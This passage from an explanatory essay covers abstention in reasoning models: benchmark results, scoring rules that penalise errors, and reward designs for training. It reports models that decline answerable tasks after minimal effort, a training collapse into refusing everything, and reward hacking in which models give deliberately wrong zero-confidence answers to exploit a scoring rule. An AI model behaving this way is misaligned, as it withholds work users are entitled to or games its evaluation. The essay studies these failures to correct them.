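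Two of the models were reasoning models that developers had trained from ordinary ones, so each could be compared directly with its original. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had covered. Kirichenko and colleagues then varied the thinking limit of one of them, s1.1-32B, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

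The reasoning traces often included doubt that was missing from the final answers. Sometimes the model made up the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only definite, checkable answers. In Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from every stage of training, abstention dropped after the stage that used this kind of reward. A system prompt describing when to decline improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

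In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models flawed mathematics problems, such as ones with a missing condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems. Otherwise, they made up an answer or kept reasoning without settling on one until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues interrupted these unfinished traces and asked for an immediate answer, more than half produced a correct "I don't know" at some point. A probe of the models' hidden states could also distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, with accuracy mostly above 80% by the end of the trace.

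R1-Distill-Llama-8B used an average of 5,088 tokens on flawed problems and 3,446 on sound ones, while Qwen3-14B used about the same number on both kinds. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people, by contrast, spent less time on problems that called for abstention than on hard problems with an answer.

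### Questions the model may get wrong

In the AIME experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, longer thinking helped separate right answers from wrong ones. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the models never decided to abstain. They always answered, and an external rule discarded the answer if the probability of its tokens was below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

At the 0.95 threshold and a small budget, few answers passed, but those were very accurate. As the budget grew, more answers passed and their accuracy sometimes fell, because the models were attempting harder problems. More thinking led to fewer abstentions here too, but the total score improved. With a penalty of L = 1 for a wrong answer, the 0.95 threshold gave both models a much better score than answering everything. DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B gained about equally from longer thinking when they answered everything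 and were scored on ordinary accuracy, but DeepSeek gained much more when wrong answers were penalized.

### How both results can hold

Thinking can resolve doubt about a question that has an answer. Suppose a system is 60% sure of its answer on each of 100 such questions, and L is 3. It should abstain on all of them. After more thinking, it is 95% sure on 70 and 20% sure on the other 30. It should now answer the 70, for an expected total of 56 points. The drop in abstentions from 100 to 30 is an improvement.

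On 100 questions with no answer, the system should abstain on every one, however long it thinks. If it abstains less after more thinking, the extra thinking has led it to answer questions it should have declined. We can't distinguish this from the improvement in the first case by counting abstentions unless we know what kind of questions they were. AbstentionBench labels its questions only as answerable or unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out. A model that sensibly declines an answerable question it would probably get wrong looks overcautious on such a test.

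The two experiments also differ in what makes the decision to decline. Jurayj and colleagues' rule needs only a useful signal of confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues' models had to detect the problem and then decline, and the interrupted traces suggest that many failures occur at the second step. An outside rule can take over that step. When Liu and colleagues used their probe to monitor the trace and steer the model towards abstaining, R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 61% of the flawed problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on sound problems fell from 62% to 61%. Its traces on flawed problems were also less than half as long.

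Jurayj and colleagues' own signal is less certain to work on questions with no answer, since every problem they used had one. Once a trace has assumed that the dog weighs 10 kilograms, the dose of 50 milligrams follows by simple arithmetic, and the model may well give those tokens a high probability, in which case the answer would pass the threshold.

### Do the models of 2026 decline when they should?

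The models in both of those studies are old, but tests of newer ones still find little sign that more effort makes them decline more. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, a difference well within the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt made more difference. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, for example because the object isn't there. Higher reasoning levels made GPT-5.4 decline less often.

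Current models differ widely in how readily they decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. When the right answer was replaced with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models therefore differed mainly in how reluctant they were to answer in general, not in how well they could tell when no choice was right. Some of the abstentions with the right answer present may have been sensible, if the model didn't know it.

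The clearest improvement appears in *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about land use from old satellite images. Twelve questions lacked the evidence for an answer, and each model tried them three times. Ten models declined in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, declined in 5.

Some of the newest models give up too early instead. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined in 30%, 39% and 43% of runs on questions that asked them to recognise something in the images, although the evidence was available. They declined after a median of two or three tool calls, compared with five to ten when they answered, and mostly without opening any images. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 declined in only 4% to 5% of runs on the same questions. *EarthRecord* scored these refusals as wrong.

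## Which scoring rules make it pay to find out?

A test that marks every refusal as wrong gives a model no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves this for binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This is still true with web search, because guessing remains the better policy whenever the search finds nothing.

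The paper surveyed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of hard questions from dozens of fields), used binary grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, and a reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

The proposed remedy is to announce the confidence target t described earlier and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The paper recommends doing this in the well-known benchmarks, because an extra test for hallucination has little influence if all the others reward guessing. Announcing the target also makes comparisons between models fairer. A hidden penalty favors models that answer readily if it is low and models that abstain readily if it is high, whereas models that are told the target can adjust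 how readily they answer.

### Testing the remedy

The revised version of that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of this on 4,326 short factual questions. It compares a model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell shows the average score without and then with the safeguard.

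| Model | L = 0, not announced | L = 1, not announced | L = 0, announced | L = 1, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score on plain accuracy, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. Under announced scoring, it raised every model's score. At L = 0, the researchers asked the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This used the extra computation to search for a better answer, and it gained only 0.01 or 0.02 points. The gain was larger at L = 1, between 0.03 and 0.12 points, where the extra computation served as a check. None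 of these scores includes a penalty for the extra calls.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model still has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

Some scoring has changed since 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty pushes models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. Its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 questions and an index from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and refusals lose nothing, which corresponds to L = 1. Only three models scored above zero at first, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. The current version, on Artificial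 Analysis' *All evaluations* page, keeps this scoring under the name "Net Score". Kalai and colleagues consider a fixed penalty of 1 arguably better than none. Binary grading also remains in use. Sun and colleagues, for example, counted refusals as failures in their 2026 comparison of effort settings.

### The same check under different penalties

A model can be perfectly calibrated without doing anything to reduce its uncertainty. For example, it could report 60% confidence on every question and be right on 60% of them. Its confidence would then give no indication of which answers are wrong. Finding out takes more computation, and the scoring rule determines whether that computation raises the model's score.

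The table varies only the penalty L. The system's confidence is 0.6, and it uses the earlier check, which passes a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The last column uses the equivalent 0–1 scale described earlier, where abstaining scores L/(1 + L) and a mistake scores 0.

| Penalty (L) | Answer when p exceeds | Score without the check | Score with it | Value of the check | Value on the 0–1 scale |
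|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1875 | 0.16 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 6.75 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Out of 100 answers, 38 fail the check, and 32 of those are wrong. Withholding all 38 avoids 32 mistakes but loses 6 right answers, which changes the average score by 0.32L − 0.06 points per question. This is a gain only when L is above 0.1875. Below that, the system should give even the answers that fail.

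Once L reaches 1.5, a system without the check should abstain on everything. The check lets it give the 62 answers that pass, 54 of them right, for an average score of 0.54 − 0.08L per question. The check's value therefore peaks at L = 1.5, where the answering threshold equals the system's present confidence of 0.6. The peak stays there when scores are put on a 0–1 scale, so it isn't just an effect of larger penalties widening the range of scores.

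Binary grading does reward a search that finds a better answer, as in the paracetamol example. It also rewards a check if failing it points to another answer. If B is the only alternative to A, switching to B whenever A fails the check raises accuracy from 60% to 86%. But if the failure leaves the system with no good answer, the check doesn't improve its score, because the system will guess anyway.

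A very large penalty also removes the reason to check. Passing one check raises confidence to only 0.87, so from L = 6.75 the system should abstain whatever the result. More checks can make checking worthwhile again if their errors are independent. Passing two raises confidence to 0.97, and at L = 9 the pair is worth 0.34 points, before deducting anything for the computation used. If the checks share the same errors, confidence may never get high enough, as in the earlier example of unanimous attempts.

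### Rewarding a forecaster for doing research

Economists have studied the same problem with a forecaster who can do costly research before stating a probability. A scoring rule scores the forecaster on the stated probability and what then happens. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief is always the best policy.

Let r be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let x be 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. The quadratic score is

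1 − (x − r)².

A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects 0.76 points from reporting 0.6, 0.75 from reporting 0.5 and 0.60 from reporting 1. The simpler score 1 − |x − r| isn't proper, since the same forecaster would expect 0.52 points for the truth and 0.60 for claiming certainty. The logarithmic score is

1 + log₂(the probability given to what actually happened).

It is proper as well, but a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong loses an infinite number of points.

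Proper scoring rules can differ greatly in how much they reward research, and some barely reward it. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. It arose in their own classes, where students grade one another's work and earn a score for matching the teaching staff's marks. Suppose the average mark is 0.8 out of 1 and marks typically differ from it by 0.1. Under the quadratic score, a student who reports 0.8 every time without reading anything earns about 0.99 points out of 1.

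A graph of a truthful forecaster's expected score against their belief shows which rules avoid this. For every proper rule, the curve is straight or bends upwards. Research moves the belief up or down, and the expected gain is the curve's average height at the new beliefs minus its height at the old one. On a straight stretch, the rises and falls cancel, so research doesn't improve the expected score. The gain is largest when the curve bends sharply at the starting belief. With a penalty for mistakes, the curve is flat up to the answering threshold and then rises in a straight line, which is why the check was worth most when the threshold was 0.6.

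Li and colleagues prove that if every score must lie between 0 and 1, the strongest incentive comes from a V-shaped curve with its tip at the prior mean, the belief held before any research. The designer needs to know only that mean, not what the research might reveal. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) presents such a rule as a choice between two bets. At a prior of 0.6, the forecaster can bet that the answer is right and earn 2/3 of a point if it is, or bet that it is wrong and earn 1 point if it is. Without research, either bet earns 0.4 points on average. Running the check and betting accordingly raises the average to 0.68, a gain of 0.28.

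The best penalty for mistakes gave only 0.17 on the same scale, because a system that abstains gets the same credit whether or not the withheld answer was right. Under the V-shaped rule, the system would also gain from rejecting a wrong answer.

That advantage is hard to use with a language model. The theory assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, but a model chooses the answer whose correctness it is predicting. It could write nonsense, bet against it and earn the full point. The quadratic score has the same flaw, since a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 also earns 1. Adding a point for a right answer fixes the quadratic score. A truthful model's expected score is then 1 + p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The added point doesn't change the value of checking a given answer.

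Ordinary credit for abstaining is enough in the simple case where a question has two equally likely answers and effort either reveals the right one or reveals nothing. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022), the rule that needs the smallest maximum score to induce effort gives full marks for a right answer, half marks for reporting that nothing turned up, and zero for a mistake. This is the same as L = 1. If the effort is worth making only when it raises the expected score by at least c, and it succeeds with probability s, the full score has to be at least 2c/s, so work that seldom succeeds needs a much larger reward.

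### One rule for questions of different difficulty

A benchmark applies the same scoring rule to every question, but a model's initial confidence varies widely between questions. The table shows what the 0.9/0.2 check is worth at three levels of initial confidence, with all scores between 0 and 1.

| Confidence before the check | Penalty of 1.5 | V with its tip at 0.6 | V with its tip at the confidence in the first column | Quadratic score |
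|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.120 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.009 |

A scoring rule with a single sharp bend gives no reward for checking an answer when the system is already nearly sure of it or has little confidence in it. The quadratic score always gives some reward for checking, but at each of these confidence levels it gives less than half of the best possible reward.

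Li and colleagues prove that this weakness is unavoidable when the designer doesn't know the prior. If a rule designed for the particular question could make research worth c points, the quadratic score makes it worth at least c². No single rule can guarantee more than 8c²/(1 − 4c)² when c is small. If c is 0.01, the quadratic score guarantees 0.0001 and no rule can guarantee more than about 0.0009. A general-purpose rule may therefore give almost no reward for gathering small pieces of evidence, such as by rechecking a long derivation.

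Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, ask which rule has the best worst case. They limit the forecaster's expected score instead of the score in each outcome, which lets the logarithmic rule compete. When the prior is known, they also arrive at a V. When it isn't, the answer depends on how evidence arrives:

- If the designer knows only that each piece of evidence shifts beliefs by some minimum amount (measured by variance), the quadratic score is the best smooth rule as that amount shrinks. Its curve bends equally everywhere, so no starting belief is neglected.
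- If the forecaster predicts a biased coin by tossing it repeatedly, the logarithmic score is best. One more toss shifts beliefs less when the coin nearly always lands the same way. Under the quadratic score, a toss is worth only 36% as much at a belief of 0.1 as at 0.5. The logarithmic curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1, which makes up for this.

A system that estimates its pass rate by attempting a question many times is in much the same position as the coin tosser. But if thinking has the entropy cost used in rational inattention, the reward under the logarithmic score and the cost of thinking are both proportional to the uncertainty removed. The system should then either think until it is certain or not think at all.

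Stating the threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, can solve part of the problem by producing more checking than a secret threshold would. Suppose that a test draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and gives a credit of t for abstaining. If the model has to state its confidence p before it learns t, its expected score is (1 + p²)/2, which is half of the quadratic score with the added point for a right answer. At a confidence of 0.6, the check is then worth 0.06 on every question, so a model that loses 0.08 points per check never runs it. If the test announces t first, the average value is still 0.06, but it is concentrated on thresholds near 0.6, and the model should run the check whenever t is between 0.37 and 0.74.

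Sharing one grade among many items also weakens the incentive. Suppose a grading rubric has 20 yes-or-no items, each 50–50 beforehand, and careful reading has a 1 in 20 chance of settling each one. If each item counts for a twentieth of the grade, careful reading raises the expected grade by 0.025 points. If the reader may choose one item to be scored on, it raises the expected grade by 0.32 points, because there is a 64% chance of settling at least one item. For exams where each task needs separate effort, Hartline and colleagues show that one of two simple rules is always within a constant factor of the best. The first adds up the scores to a cap, and the second gives full marks to anyone who passes a threshold and nothing to everyone else.

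### When the forecaster dislikes risk

All these results assume that the forecaster cares only about the average score. Liu and Saona give an example with a quadratic rule that pays up to $100. An analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success can report 75% and receive $93.75 if it succeeds or $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees $75. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50% despite believing 75%, so the rule is no longer proper.

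If the designer knows how cautious the forecaster is, a suitably adjusted rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best choice again, and the best rule for encouraging research still bends at the prior. If the rule has to work at every level of caution, almost the only useful one left pays a fixed prize when the outcome the forecaster called likelier happens, and that rule always bends at 50%.

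Caution can make a person willing to pay either more or less to find out. In one example with this prize rule, research raises the chance of winning 1 unit of money from 50% to 75%. A risk-neutral person would pay up to 0.25 for the research and a moderately cautious person up to 0.263, but this maximum falls towards zero as caution becomes extreme. These findings apply more to people and companies whose income depends on the score than to a model that developers train to maximise its average reward.

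### Incentives and actual stakes

The scoring rule that most rewards checking isn't always the best one for the user. Suppose the right penalty for a wrong drug dose is L = 9 and the system's confidence is 0.6. Setting the penalty at L = 1.5 gives the largest reward for a single check. But the system would then give any dose that passed the check, with its confidence at 0.87, and each of those answers would lose the user 0.29 points on average under the right penalty.

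If the score instead uses the true penalty and subtracts the true cost of computation, the system gains from a check exactly when the user does. Li and colleagues need a stronger incentive because an instructor can't observe a student's effort. AI developers can count the tokens, so they can subtract that cost directly and choose L to match the harm.

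## What happens when models are trained with a price on errors or on length?

Developers can include the wrong-answer penalty L and a penalty per token in the training reward. A scoring rule defines a best policy, but training adjusts a model's existing behavior in many small steps, which can lead to a different policy.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning on answers scored by a verifier. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raschka explains that DeepSeek-R1's training recipe rewarded only the final answer and its format. The model still learned to backtrack and correct itself in its reasoning trace, presumably because such traces more often ended in right answers.

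A response's score counts only in comparison with the model's other responses to the same question. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds eight times, with two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions. Under binary grading, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six responses has −0.58, so training discourages abstentions as much as mistakes. Most versions of this training also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

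### One point for a mistake

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. With these rewards, abstentions in the group above would have an advantage of +0.16, because the average reward is slightly negative. The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The binary reward here was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

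| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 0.05 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.21 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 0.37 |

On a subset of questions that almost no method got right, the model trained with the three-part reward abstained 84.5% of the time. Models trained for accuracy alone answered nearly all of these questions incorrectly.

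The three-part reward is the scoring rule with L = 1, so answering earns 2p − 1 points on average. The threshold is therefore 0.5 for every question, whether it is about a film or a drug dose.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold for answering. If abstaining earns r points, the system should answer when 2p − 1 > r, which means p > (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried r = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As r increased, the share of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. They conclude that r = 0 works best, but they compared the three models on a score that gives abstentions 0 points. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores highest, with 0.52 points per question against 0.49 for the model trained with r = 0.

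*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r for two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
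| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The same change in the reward made the larger model more selective about which questions it answered and made the smaller one stop answering. The tests had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

### Varying the reward from question to question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. They estimate p as the share of right answers among the group's non-abstaining responses, and value an abstention at 1 − 2p, the expected loss it avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. An abstention is worth 1 point if every answer is wrong and −1 if every answer is right.

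When they put this value directly into the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. On hard questions, highly rewarded abstentions raise the group's average reward, which shrinks the advantage of the few right answers. They therefore left the reward at +1, 0 and −1, and added 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage after comparing rewards with the group's average.

The gains were modest. On AbstentionBench, the method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets. The score combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its refusals were warranted. Each result comes from a single training run, and if the two were equally likely to win on each set, the method would still win on at least 17 about 36% of the time.

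The variable reward also leaves the threshold at 0.5, since abstaining is better when 1 − 2p > 2p − 1, or p < 0.5. It gives a stronger incentive on very easy and very hard questions but doesn't depend on the stakes. Pan and colleagues mention another method that does, in which the user states a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1 points. By the formula above, this puts the threshold at t.

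### Full marks for abstaining

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if another model found no contradiction between it and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. An "I don't know" earned 1 point because it contradicts nothing.

After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's questions about obscure facts. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and its selective accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In biographies, where the model could leave out doubtful claims, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

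A model that maximized only this reward would never answer, because every answer risks a contradiction. The anchor prevented this by keeping the model close to its original behavior. With a weaker anchor, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The 55.2% therefore reflects the strength of the anchor and the length of training, and doesn't correspond to any particular L. At L = 1, the trained model would still lose about 0.09 points per PopQA question, so it should have abstained even more.

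### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a penalty for errors can train a model to refuse even questions it answers well.

Suppose that half of the training questions have p = 0.9, the other half have p = 0.2, and L is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy half only. But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, and the collapse proceeds in four steps:

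1. Large losses on the hard questions push the model towards abstaining.
2. The same parameters govern all questions, so the model also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.
3. Soon all the responses to a question are abstentions. Each one earns 0, which is also the group's average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the chance of answering is 0.1%, a group of eight responses contains an answer less than 1% of the time.
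4. The anchor, which should pull the model back, has almost stopped pulling as well.

The last step is the new part of the proof. Let a be the probability that the model answers, v the log odds of answering, v₀ their original value and β the strength of the anchor. For a single question, training pushes v by an amount proportional to

a(1 − a) × [p − L(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)].

The β term is the anchor's pull, which grows as v moves away from v₀. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies both this pull and the reward term, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when a is 0.001. If each question had its own v, a would never fall that low on the easy questions, because their reward term is positive from the start. The collapse happens only when the questions share parameters and answering all of them would lose points overall.

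The average reward rises towards 0 throughout, so a developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the designed penalty. If one of eight responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L is. The confidence threshold for answering therefore moves to 0.5. With L = 4.5, the threshold should be 0.82, but training now also encourages the model to answer when its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.82.

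Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B without that division, so that it couldn't be the cause. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

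The researchers chose a mix of questions that met the conditions for a collapse, and they restricted the model's first token to either "answer" or "refuse". They didn't test refusals in free text. They suggest that *TruthRL* and *TIAR* avoided the collapse because both used L = 1, where the lost penalty makes no difference, and because answering every question probably didn't lose points on their training data.

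The results for the two medical exam models fit this account. Before training, Granite would have lost 0.06 points per question by answering everything. That is worse than abstaining when r is 0 or 0.3, but better when r is −0.25. After training, Granite abstained heavily at 0 and 0.3 but not at −0.25. Qwen would have earned 0.35 points per question by answering everything, more than abstaining earned at any of the four settings, and it never collapsed.

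### Training confidence and deciding later

The fix is to remove abstaining from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and it is scored on both. Since every training response contains an answer, no group consists entirely of abstentions. When the model is in use, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L).

The score for confidence is the quadratic score, or Brier score, from the last section. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models on the version that adds a point for a right answer. Apart from a constant, a calibrated model earns p² points on average under this version, so it always gains by being right more often.

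The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this. In a toy task, the model trained with it gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was zero. A model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. Under the logarithmic version (with natural logarithms), a model that has a 0.344 chance of being right and reports that confidence loses 0.30 points on average, so it scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0 points. Under the Brier version, the honest attempt earns 0.12 points on average, more than the 0 points for a deliberate mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the failure to the logarithmic penalty having no limit.

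Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a calibrated model's expected reward is p², where p is its probability of answering correctly. The slope of p² is zero at p = 0, so a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets no initial gradient toward correct answers. With double weight on correctness, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions where its confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the model's hidden state, so they haven't shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

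Confidence estimates can also come from a separate model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a copy of the model to judge whether each answer was right. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate. Using the original model's own confidence after calibration, it answered only 20.2%, with a 23.0% error rate.

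They also tried four kinds of reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors, and none gave a consistent gain. It was unclear whether a penalty that matched the threshold announced in the question worked better than a fixed one. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked. On a second set of questions, with calibration carried over from TriviaQA, the separate judge still scored worse than always abstaining.

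### Paying for useful reasoning

None of these rewards includes a price for thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took one from Russell and Wefald's theory of the value of computation. The reward for a reasoning trace is

ln P(right answer, given the question and the trace) − ln P(right answer, given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens.

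The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability the model gives the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The model wrote four traces for each question. The researchers kept those with an above-average reward, trained the original model on them, and ran this cycle five times.

The baseline was STaR, an earlier method that keeps every trace leading to a right answer, however long. Llama-3.1-8B's traces averaged 146 tokens, compared with 215 under STaR, and its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9%. Llama-3.2-3B's traces averaged 171 tokens, compared with 223, and its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 47.4%. The traces were clearly shorter, but the differences in accuracy are close to the margin of error. Traces were also up to 50.3% shorter on easy questions, which the model could answer without reasoning, than on hard ones.

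The logarithm makes this reward differ from the value of computation defined earlier. A trace that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.10 earns 2.3 points, although the model will still usually be wrong. A trace that raises it from 0.50 to 0.99 earns 0.7. With L = 0, the first trace is worth at most 0.09 points to a user and the second at most 0.49.

### Flat penalties and difficulty

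A simpler method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. In principle, this works if the penalty reflects the resources a token actually uses, because a model that weighs each question separately will still think at length where that helps. But too high a penalty removes useful thought, and training may teach the model to be brief in general instead of judging each question.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a general reasoning model, describes a length penalty that depends on a problem's difficulty. The standard version applies only to responses near the maximum length. The new version multiplies the penalty on right answers by s^γ, where s is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed and γ is a constant (unrelated to the γ above). With γ = 1, a right answer to a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts incurs an eighth of the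 penalty. Responses cut off at the limit always incur the full penalty, so the model can't benefit from reaching it.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that a problem deserves more thought, as the division of a fixed budget showed. This rule partly avoids treating it as proof by giving the discount only to right answers, so a problem that the model never solves gets no discount.

Adaptive penalties can still reduce accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that one such penalty shortened responses by 28% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and by 40% and 2.5 points for Qwen3-32B. For the smaller model, the penalty is worthwhile only if the tokens saved per question are worth more than 1.6% of a correct answer.

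### Training the effort setting

Developers can also train one model under many per-token penalties and let the user choose among them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). During reinforcement learning, the prompt states an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty per token shrinks exponentially as the level rises. The training program doesn't directly compare responses from different effort levels, since the same response would earn a different reward at each level.

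Suppose that a 2,000-token trace has a 70% chance of success and a 10,000-token trace has a 90% chance. If low effort deducts 0.05 points per thousand tokens, the short trace earns 0.60 points on average and the long one 0.40. If high effort deducts 0.005, the short trace earns 0.69 and the long one 0.85. The effort setting thus works like a step cost c that the user chooses. The length penalty doesn't change L, so a user who asks for high effort reduces the penalty for longer reasoning without increasing the penalty for mistakes.

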